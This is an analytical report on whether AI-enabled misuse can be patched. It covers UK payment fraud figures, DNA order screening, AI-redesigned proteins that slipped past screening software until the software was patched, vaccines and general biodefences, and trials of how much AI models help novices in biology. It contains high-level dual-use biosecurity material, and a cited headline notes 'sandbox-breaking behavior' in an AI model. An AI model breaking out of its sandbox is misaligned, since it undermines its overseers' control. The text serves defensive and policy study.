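An AI model can make it easier for fraudsters to switch to another kind of fraud. Someone who copied payment cards needed new skills and contacts to move into online fraud, but someone who has downloaded a language model to write fake invoices can probably use it for romance scams the same day. The model may have lost offensive value against companies that check their invoices, but the total harm it does will fall by less.

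### Payments with and without the customer's consent

British banks count two main kinds of payment fraud. In unauthorised fraud, someone other than the customer makes the payment, for instance with a stolen card number. In authorised fraud, a criminal tricks the customer into making it.

| Year | Unauthorised losses | Authorised losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £783.8m | £420.7m |
| 2021 | £730.4m | £583.2m |
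| 2022 | £726.9m | £485.2m |
| 2023 | £708.7m | £459.7m |
| 2024 | £744.2m | £484.0m |
| 2025 | £703.4m | £576.4m |

In 2025 losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5% and losses from authorised fraud rose by 19%. There were 3.8 million unauthorised cases, costing about £184 each, and 248,000 authorised ones, costing about £2,300 each. Banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. UK Finance gives no matching figure for authorised fraud, so readers can't tell from its report what share of those scams banks stop.

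The totals partly support the idea that unauthorised fraud is patchable and authorised fraud is not. Banks can change the checks on a card payment, but they have no equivalent fix when a customer has been persuaded to pay. However, authorised losses have not risen steadily and were still slightly below their 2021 level.

The breakdown of authorised fraud fits less well. In what UK Finance calls malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a genuine person or company, but a criminal diverts the money, for example by posing as the victim's solicitor and sending new account details. These scams made up over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to fraudsters who pose as a company's chief executive, as in the cloned-voice case, were only £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021.

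In the other scams, the victim intends to pay the criminal because they believe in a false investment, purchase or romance. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million, about half of which came from fake investments.

The difference is probably that redirection depends on a false claim that a bank can check. If a customer believes she is paying her solicitor, the bank can compare the solicitor's name with the name on the account and warn her if they don't match. A fake investment company may have an account in its own name, in which case the names match. Its victims often start with small payments that look normal, and they tend to ignore warnings because they trust the company. Romance scams involve almost ten payments on average, and delaying a payment by a day will do little for a victim who has believed the story for six months.

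Unauthorised fraud isn't entirely patchable either, since much of it now depends on persuading customers to reveal their passcodes. Whether the customer consented to the payment is therefore only a rough guide to patchability. A better guide is whether the attack relies on something that someone can check or replace, such as a voice, a password or the name on an account.

Online platforms could check for fraud too. About two-thirds of authorised fraud cases start online, often with an advert or a post on social media. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one large platform in a trial, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts. The trade body has an interest in this argument, because its members have to reimburse many victims and would like technology companies to share the cost. But a platform can block an advert before anyone has started to believe in the investment it promotes.

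Victims got back £354 million of their authorised losses in 2025. Reimbursement doesn't itself prevent fraud, but it may lead to patches, since a bank that has to refund its customers has more reason to stop fraudulent payments.

### Looking for AI in the figures

None of these categories separates fraud that involved AI from fraud that did not. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection and helped produce the report, write that criminals use AI to improve impersonation scams and use deepfakes to pass identity checks when opening accounts. BioCatch also reports that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025, but does not say how many involved AI.

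Losses from card accounts opened in other people's names fell from £31.8 million in 2023 to £16.1 million in 2025. We might expect them to have risen if deepfakes were defeating identity checks on a large scale. Losses in telephone banking, which should be an obvious target for cloned voices, halved in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance says that software that recognises customers' voices is still effective, but also that fewer people now bank by phone. These figures are mildly reassuring about the two checks, but they don't cover every kind of account and can't rule out a sharp rise in 2026.

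The rise in investment scams is equally weak evidence that AI is making fraud worse. Banks record a loss when they confirm the fraud, and many of the scams they confirmed in 2025 probably began earlier. Since October 2024 British banks have also had to refund most victims of authorised fraud, which may have encouraged more people to report it.

Losses also depend on what both scammers and banks do. If AI doubled the number of fraud attempts but also helped banks block a larger share of them, total losses could stay the same while the banks' work became much harder. To estimate how much voice cloning helps scammers, a researcher would need to know how many victims would have hung up on an ordinary impostor. A woman who sent money to someone she thought was her son may never find out whether the voice was synthetic, and she probably didn't record the call.

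## Screening of DNA orders

A company that makes DNA can refuse to make the gene for a toxin, even though nobody can update the human body to resist it. Similarly, a bank can stop a payment even if its customer believes the scammer.

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides. Their order in a gene determines which protein a cell builds, and some proteins are poisonous or help viruses infect their hosts. A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company online and receive the DNA by mail. Screening rules also cover RNA, a closely related molecule, so they usually refer to "nucleic acids".

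An AI model can help someone design a dangerous protein, but the design can't harm anyone until the protein is made. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that researchers still regard DNA synthesis as the key step for intercepting misuse.

### How a supplier checks an order

Under guidance the US government issued in 2010, screening software takes every stretch of 200 nucleotides in a DNA order and searches a database for the closest match. If that match belongs to a pathogen or toxin on an official control list, the software flags the order. The 2023 version of the guidance exempts stretches that also occur in unregulated organisms, since dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless ones.

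A flagged order may still go ahead, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a virus. Gammack, whose company makes DNA, explains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before filling such an order.

Screening software is good at recognising known threats. NIST, the US government's standards institute, prepared 999 stretches of DNA, about half from regulated pathogens and half from harmless organisms, and tested six screening tools on them without revealing which were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that every tool caught at least 95% of the dangerous stretches and classified at least 97% of the whole set correctly. The tools mostly made different mistakes, so a majority vote among them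 would have been right every time. However, NIST deliberately chose clear-cut cases, and real orders are often less clear.

About half of the false alarms came from a harmless strain of *E. coli* that laboratories routinely use but that has dangerous relatives. Someone has to follow up each one, and Laird and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may miss a real threat.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

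Screening software turned out to have a weakness like that of a plagiarism checker, which can miss a good paraphrase because it looks for copied sentences. A protein is a chain of smaller units that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AI design tools can propose a very different chain that should fold into nearly the same shape, so software that compares chains may find no match.

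In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used freely available AI tools to generate variants of dangerous proteins, then ran the variants through the software that suppliers use to screen DNA orders. The software could not detect them reliably. Microsoft, where the project began, says that thousands got through.

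The developers of the screening tools, several of whom were co-authors, then wrote patches. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, Wittmann and colleagues reported that the patched tools detected 97% of variants on average. This figure covers only the variants that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the original protein.

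Nobody showed in a laboratory that the variants were dangerous. A protein with the right predicted shape may still do nothing, so the number of variants that got through screening overstates the number of working toxins that would have. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory study that tried the whole process with harmless proteins. The results suggest that the design tools may not yet be able to make a working protein that looks different enough to get past the patched software. This is reassuring about the tools in the study, but later tools may not have the same limit.

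The design tools were already public, but patches to the screening software reduced their offensive value. Screening companies had released the patches before the paper came out, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. This was possible because, unlike with GPT-2, there was a program to fix and a small group of people who could fix it.

### Shorter sequences

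Customers also order pieces of DNA much shorter than a gene, which give the software less to compare. The US guidance therefore recommended lowering the minimum length for screening from 200 nucleotides to 50 by 2026.

For their 2026 follow-up, Wittmann and colleagues cut 5,505 sequences (redesigned variants and the natural proteins they came from) into about 700,000 pieces between 25 and 200 nucleotides long. They did the same with 1,036 harmless sequences. They then gave the pieces to four patched screening tools and counted a sequence as caught if a tool flagged at least one of its pieces.

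Two of the tools did about as well with pieces of around 50 nucleotides as with whole sequences, and needed no further changes. A third missed many dangerous sequences and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The paper combines misses and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. At 50 nucleotides the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8, so a supplier's choice of software matters a good deal.

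The test was easier than it sounds because it included only variants that at least three of the four tools had already caught when screening the whole sequence. It measures whether the tools can still recognise those variants from pieces, but not how well they detect the variants it left out.

The screening tools flagged fewer pieces as the resemblance to natural proteins fell. Wittmann and colleagues think today's design tools mostly can't produce working proteins that differ enough to defeat the patched software. If later design tools can, better databases and lower thresholds won't solve the problem, because there will be too little resemblance left to detect.

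### Screening by predicted function

The alternative is to predict what a protein would do, whatever its sequence resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is feasible because so few possible proteins do anything useful or harmful. Even for a simple task such as sticking to a particular molecule, fewer than one sequence in 100 billion may work. A working protein has to fold stably and have the right chemical groups in the right places. These requirements leave patterns that an AI model can learn from known examples and may be able to recognise in new ones.

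A screening tool also only has to check whether a particular harmful function can be ruled out, which is easier than working out everything a protein does. Abel and colleagues propose a small, specialised model for each such function. If the model can't confidently rule the function out, a person would review the order. They would start with toxins, which scientists have studied for decades, and leave functions that depend on complicated interactions with the body until later.

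False alarms could become a serious problem as the number of models grows. Suppose each model wrongly flags one harmless order in 1,000, and the models' errors are independent. A supplier with 50 models would then send almost 5% of its harmless orders to a human reviewer. The training data could also be dangerous, since a list of changes that leave a toxin working would help a poisoner. Abel and colleagues therefore want secure institutions to keep the data and give suppliers only the finished models.

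Short pieces are difficult for this method too, because they may contain too little information to predict any function. The software would probably have to consider the customer and other orders. According to Wittmann and colleagues, none of the early systems that predict function or use this kind of context is ready for suppliers.

### How screening does on the five tests

Screening passes the test of existence, since some suppliers have done it since the late 2000s. At a supplier that screens, completeness is high for known sequences and somewhat lower for redesigned ones. But good software does not ensure that suppliers stop the orders they should. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fictitious organisation placed such orders. Most suppliers filled them, including most of the members tested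 from the industry's own screening consortium.

An update to a screening tool can protect every supplier that uses it within weeks or months, but persuading other suppliers to start screening takes much longer. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. The US government issued its first voluntary guidance in 2010, and its first policy with real penalties will not be in full force until 2027.

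Screening is a fairly small burden for society but a larger one for suppliers. Gammack says that it is expensive to run, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. Zakaria and colleagues cite cost-benefit studies for Britain and the EU that found screening worthwhile even after counting such burdens.

Screening is only moderately durable. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects, write that AI agents may already have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches. They also acknowledge that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. Their concerns deserve some weight because they have championed screening for years.

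### Suppliers that do not screen

Coverage is the weakest point. Of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only 69 have screening that outsiders can identify, according to Zakaria and colleagues. These figures don't show how much DNA is sold unscreened, because some suppliers may screen without saying so and the count gives small and large companies equal weight. Mehta and Hopkins say that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. Researchers interviewed across 15 African countries, however, reported little or no screening by the companies they used.

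Increasing the share of orders that go to suppliers that screen can stop more dangerous orders than improving the screening software. Suppose 80% of dangerous orders go to suppliers that screen, and those suppliers stop 97% of them. About 22% of dangerous orders will get through. If the software improves until it stops 99.9%, about 20% will still get through. If the share going to screening suppliers rises to 95% with the original software, only about 8% will. Real attackers would do better than these figures suggest, because they would look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

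Suppliers also have a financial reason not to screen. A company that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner, so it may win customers from competitors that screen. Many suppliers have therefore asked governments to require screening.

Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want it to be hard for an attacker to find out which suppliers might let an order through. These aims partly conflict, because honest customers who must use certified suppliers need to know which ones are certified.

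### The law

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, a national policy on nucleic acid screening. It replaces a 2024 framework that also made screening a condition of federal research funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives the most detailed account in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

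Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified, check its customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by posing as an attacker. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027.

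Privately funded buyers are exempt. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both privately and federally funded buyers may decide to screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require it. A later administration can also rewrite the policy, and NIST's part depends on funding it may not get. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but points out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy, but thinks some of its key terms are vague and the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a gap.

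Two bipartisan bills on DNA order screening are pending, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would require every supplier that sells to US customers to screen orders, and would set up audits and adversarial tests. NTI wants lawmakers to combine the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

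| Place | Measure | Status | Who must screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 | Full force from October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists |
| United States | S. 3741 | Pending | All suppliers to US customers |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell nucleic acids in the EU |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Published | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary |
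| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled | Private suppliers |
| China | No national policy | None | Nobody, though some large suppliers say they screen |

The European proposal has the heaviest fines, up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. New Zealand's bill has stalled in a dispute over its rules on genetically modified organisms, which have little to do with screening.

American rules could have considerable influence abroad, since US customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that if every supplier to the US market had to screen, the rules might reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. That depends on foreign suppliers screening all their customers, not just American ones. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that customers could send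 their orders to more permissive countries if America alone required screening.

### Machines that print DNA

A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes custom DNA on site. No outside supplier then sees the sequence, so the screening has to be built into the machine.

The 2024 framework covered the sale of DNA synthesis machines. NSTM-6 also covers their use, by requiring that a machine run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. If it works, this control will be stronger than a check on the buyer, because a dishonest employee may later use a machine that an honest laboratory bought.

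The requirement applies only to new machines. 王 also quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who is concerned about the many machines already in use. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back. Like unsupported routers, these machines will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them, and there is no deadline for doing so. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

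### How far to rely on this checkpoint

Screening DNA orders still works after someone has removed the safeguards inside an AI model. A supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer used a closed model, a downloaded one or a textbook. A flagged order can also give the police a lead before anyone is hurt, which a refusal by an open-weight model on someone's own computer cannot do.

AI companies have noticed this advantage. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for compulsory screening. Their companies have an interest in such a rule, because DNA suppliers, not AI developers, would do most of the work. But leaders of American DNA companies signed the letter too.

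The case against relying on screening is that a single successful attacker could start an epidemic, so even a 3% failure rate is hard to accept. Gronvall adds that even perfect screening of synthetic DNA orders would leave other routes to a dangerous organism open.

Screening is worth doing despite these objections, though it should not be treated as sufficient. Most would-be attackers are not experts, and a checkpoint that forces them to find an unusual supplier or learn a harder method will probably stop many of them. The objections matter more for decisions about releasing AI models. A developer who publishes a strong biological design tool because DNA companies screen orders is relying on hundreds of suppliers, many of which may not screen, and on software that someone must keep improving as fast as the design tools. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines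 and hospital preparedness, which would still help if a dangerous order got through.

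## The human body as a target

If a dangerous order gets past a DNA supplier, the remaining defences are people's immune systems and any barriers between people and the disease. Biology is often called the clearest case of an unpatchable target because nobody can update a human body remotely, each person has to acquire immunity separately, and knowledge of how to cause disease does not go out of date.

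### Whether the body is really unpatchable

Defenders cannot update the human body remotely, as they can software, but they can change what people are exposed to. For example, cities that began filtering and chlorinating their water a century ago protected every household from water-borne diseases at once.

People gain immunity one at a time, through vaccination or infection, but each immune person also helps protect others by being less likely to pass the disease on. If each case would infect R people in a population without immunity, an epidemic shrinks once the immune share is above 1 − 1/R, which is two-thirds when R is three. A vaccine that blocks only 80% of infections would then have to reach 83% of people. If R is six, that vaccine can't stop the spread by itself even if everyone takes it. Poisons don't spread from person to person, so protecting one person from a poison doesn't protect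 anyone else.

Immunity also fades, and babies are born without lasting protection. In terms of the decay model, r is never zero for the human body.

The claim about knowledge is the strongest of the three. An accurate account of how a disease harms people will still be accurate in fifty years, whereas an exploit for last year's browser may be useless against this year's. But the knowledge can still become less valuable to an attacker. Antibiotics now cure many infections that killed people in 1900, so knowing how to cause one is worth less wherever patients can get the drugs. It becomes worth more again if the bacteria develop resistance.

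Defenders can patch the human body against some diseases, but usually slowly, and for a new disease nobody knows in advance whether a patch is possible.

### Vaccines and the 100-day target

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best case so far. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days later. Its first volunteer got a dose in March, and the large trials began in July. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published.

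Vaccine design took two of the 326 days, so designing it faster with AI would have saved very little time. Testing and manufacturing took most of the rest. AI might still help by choosing better candidates, so that fewer fail in trials.

Vaccines also took time to reach people after they were authorised. A year after the first doses, a little over half of the world's population had received at least one, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. By then new variants were infecting many vaccinated people, although the vaccines still protected well against severe illness.

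In 2021 the G7 governments endorsed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of the World Health Organization declaring an emergency, according to Devex's *The 100 Days Mission has a loooong way to go*. The WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, so the deadline would have been 9 May. Countries had recorded fewer than 300,000 deaths by then, and about 1.5 million by the time Britain authorised a vaccine. Having a vaccine by the deadline would not have prevented all of the additional deaths, since it would still have taken months to distribute.

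The world could not reliably meet this target today. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the plan, calls the target "not yet achievable in many areas" in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). Vaccines are the best-funded part of the effort, but their funding is volatile and few candidates have reached late-stage trials. The United States, Britain, Germany and France all cut funding for international health and research in 2025, and the US closed programmes developing new vaccines and antiviral drugs. The Secretariat's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) adds that most candidate products are stuck in Phase 1, the first and smallest stage of human trials.

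The 100 days also begin only when the WHO declares an emergency, and a disease may spread for weeks before that. If cases double every week, they multiply about 20,000-fold in 100 days. Even a vaccine that met the target would therefore depend on other defences to slow the spread until it was ready.

### HIV and the limits of drugs

Some diseases have no vaccine. Scientists identified HIV in 1983, and the following year the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later there is still none, and several large trials have failed. The virus varies enormously, and it hides in immune cells, where a vaccine-trained response can't easily clear it.

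HIV drugs have done much better. The first one reached patients in 1987, and combinations that keep the virus under control for years followed in 1996. The United Nations estimates that about 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people living with HIV in 2024 were on treatment, and that 630,000 people died of related illnesses that year. Treatment doesn't remove the virus, which returns if the patient stops taking the drugs, so patients need treatment for life.

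A drug that only keeps an infected patient alive is a remedy. HIV treatment is also partly a patch, because people for whom it works well don't pass the virus to their partners. Other drugs prevent infection. In 2025 US regulators approved an injection that gives nearly complete protection, which is about as close to a vaccine as anyone has come. But it arrived 42 years after the virus was identified, and people need a new dose every six months.

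Drugs can sometimes be developed before a new pathogen appears, because related viruses often share weaknesses. Health Policy Watch's *Global Pandemic Preparedness Report Reveals Lack of Investment in Therapeutics and Vaccines* describes the 100 Days Mission's target of having two antiviral drugs for each high-risk virus family ready for mid- to late-stage trials by 2026. But drugs have had the steepest cuts of any part of the plan, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. Companies have also dropped several candidates as outbreaks waned or their priorities changed. A new coalition is supposed to revive this work, starting with two virus families, but it has little money so far.

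### Defences that work against any pathogen

Vaccines and most drugs protect against one disease or a group of related ones. Masks, clean air and some kinds of monitoring work against diseases nobody has seen before, so governments can put them in place before an attack.

A good respirator filters out particles whatever they contain. Hospitals can store reusable ones for years and hand them out in a day. But people have to own one, know there is an outbreak, and wear it properly for hours at a time. In early 2020 many hospitals ran short of masks within weeks, because governments had let their stockpiles run down.

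Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps clean the air for everyone in a building, including people who don't know they are at risk. If air mixes well and nothing else removes the particles, tripling the supply of clean air cuts their average concentration to a third. Cleaner air gives less protection to two people talking face to face, and none against diseases that spread in other ways. The main obstacle is the number of buildings. Owners would have to refit schools, offices and care homes one by one, which is much slower than updating software.

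General defences can also reduce the share of people who must be vaccinated to stop a disease spreading. Suppose R is three and cleaner air prevents 40% of infections. R falls to 1.8, so the disease still spreads, but the share of people who need immunity falls from 67% to 44%.

Early detection lets people put on respirators and scientists start on a vaccine sooner, but it is not a patch by itself, because knowing about an outbreak doesn't stop anyone from catching the disease. If cases double every week, a warning three weeks earlier lets the response start with an eighth as many cases. An ordinary test detects only the pathogen it was made for, but laboratories can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample, such as a city's sewage, and may notice an unfamiliar pathogen. According to the Secretariat, early detection was still limited in the outbreaks of 2025.

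| Defence | Whether it must wait for the pathogen | How long it takes | How widely it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Mostly, though groundwork can come first | 11 months for COVID-19; more than 40 years without one for HIV | Person by person, and late in poor countries |
| Drugs | Partly, since some work against related viruses | 4 years to the first HIV drug, 13 to effective combinations | People with access to a clinic |
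| Respirators | No | Days, if stockpiled | People who have one and wear it |
| Cleaner indoor air | No | Years to refit buildings | Everyone inside a refitted building |
| Early detection | Partly, since most tests are for known diseases | Continuous once set up | A whole city from a few sites |

Only defences that work without knowing the pathogen can therefore make a released model less useful for attacks with diseases nobody has identified yet. Their protection is incomplete, and most places haven't installed them.

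### A trial with 153 novices

How much this matters for AI depends on how much models add to what an attacker could do with a search engine and a library. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work through a series of tasks that model part of the practical work of virology. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safety filters switched off.

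Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Participants with AI got somewhat further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

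The result is evidence that AI did not cause a sudden leap in what novices could do in mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

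The trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. On the other hand, many participants didn't use the AI very well, so the trial may have understated how much it can help. Four in ten never showed it a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practice might not have helped them much, though, because people who used AI more heavily did no better on the one task where the researchers could test this.

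Novices gain far more from AI on computer-based tasks than on laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, on problems that allowed up to 13 hours of work. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that by early 2026 AI had lowered the knowledge barrier much more than the practical skill barrier.

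### What newer models add

The models in Hong's trial are now more than a year old. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic has since become less sure about skilled users as well. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted up to August, is quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). In the quoted passages, Anthropic judges that Claude Opus 4, from the series used in Hong's trial, was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It says of today's models, "we cannot make that same assurance".

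Anthropic tests its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026, the company treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as past the lower threshold, though it acknowledged that it was hard to be certain, and concluded that the model had not reached the higher one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same conclusions about that model.

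The evidence behind these judgements is mixed. Biology experts who tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of two out of four, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated one of the company's models as equal to a world leader in the field. The model was too optimistic, produced figures that turned out to be guesses, and rarely had new ideas. Users who knew the subject tended to catch its mistakes. Others carried them forward, which is a real obstacle for novices, who can't tell which parts of a confidently worded plan are wrong.

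However, a separate exercise suggests that AI can narrow the gap between specialists and other trained biologists. Anthropic and a partner asked five teams, two of which included plant disease specialists, to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. All the participants had doctorates and worked alongside AI experts, so the exercise provides little evidence about novices. It also produced plans rather than laboratory results.

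The next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did modestly better in November. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing a team's work without AI would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above three out of ten for feasibility. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agrees that the model has not crossed the higher threshold, but complains that nobody knows what score would have counted as crossing it, and doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) points out that the company's conclusion depends heavily on exercises that need many people to run. Outsiders would struggle to repeat them for every new model.

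Anthropic calls the remaining risk of catastrophe from known kinds of weapon "low, but still not negligible". That judgement depends on safeguards around the model, such as filters that screen conversations as they happen and limits on who can bypass those filters. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the public version of the latest model blocks most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead. Anthropic's judgement would therefore not apply to an open-weight model with the same abilities.

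Open models lag so little behind closed ones that they may already be better at biology than the closed models in Hong's trial, which ended in August 2025. But a developer can remove biology from the training data, as Moonshot did with cybersecurity.

A null result for mid-2025 models therefore can't settle what novices could do with current ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Somebody would have to repeat the trial with newer models, with more participants or easier tasks so that more people succeed, and preferably with users who have had longer to learn to work with AI.

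### Whether practical skill is still a barrier

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI may make information easier to get, but argue that an attack still depends on materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, which people learn by doing. Defenders can act on several of these requirements now, for example by screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they don't require governments to control which models companies release.

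In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think that experts put too much weight on tacit knowledge. They think safety assessments that rely on it may create a false sense of security, because determined people without formal training have done difficult technical work from written sources.

The main question is how much practical skill a person can learn without a teacher, and Hong's trial offers some evidence for each side. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but the work was harder than they expected and AI helped less. Yet more than half of the internet group, working without AI, succeeded at one task that was supposed to require a mentor. Some of what experts call tacit knowledge may be skills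 that people can learn from video but that nobody used to film.

Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that practical barriers still stop most novices, but some of those barriers will last longer than others. Governments can maintain and tighten controls on materials however good the models get. Relying on attackers' lack of skill doesn't patch the vulnerability, because governments have no such control over how hard laboratory work is, and it may get easier as AI learns to guide people through a camera or as laboratories automate more of their work.

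It also makes sense to start on general defences before the dispute is settled, because refitting a country's schools and hospitals takes years, while a new generation of models arrives every few months. If the sceptics are right, the money will still have bought cleaner air, which prevents ordinary colds and flu.

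## Human judgement

A lie works through the judgement of the person who hears it, so that person usually has to resist it, whereas clean water and filtered air protect people who pay no attention to them. This is why writers on AI misuse often say that nobody can patch a human being. The slogan combines the claim that human psychology is fixed with the claim that individuals learn slowly, and it leaves out the fact that institutions can often take the decision away from the individual.

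### Habits worth keeping

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent fake phishing emails to the staff of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a link about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Staff have good reason to read emails about their holidays, and a nurse who ignored them all would be harder to fool but would also miss the real ones.

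Most deception relies on habits that serve people well nearly all the time. One is trusting a familiar voice, the example Shevlane and Dafoe used. Another is taking a well-written message more seriously than a garbled one. Good prose used to be modest evidence of an honest sender, because many swindlers wrote badly. Language models have made that evidence nearly worthless, but readers still respond to it.

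An office worker who gets 100 emails a day would need an extra 50 minutes to spend 30 more seconds checking each one. People therefore read by routine and under time pressure, and doing several tasks at once makes them worse at noticing a fake, according to research reviewed in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026).

### Phishing emails written by AI

Researchers usually measure a phishing email's success by the share of recipients who click on its link. In an early test, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails written by GPT did better than generic ones but worse than emails that people wrote using a set of psychological rules.

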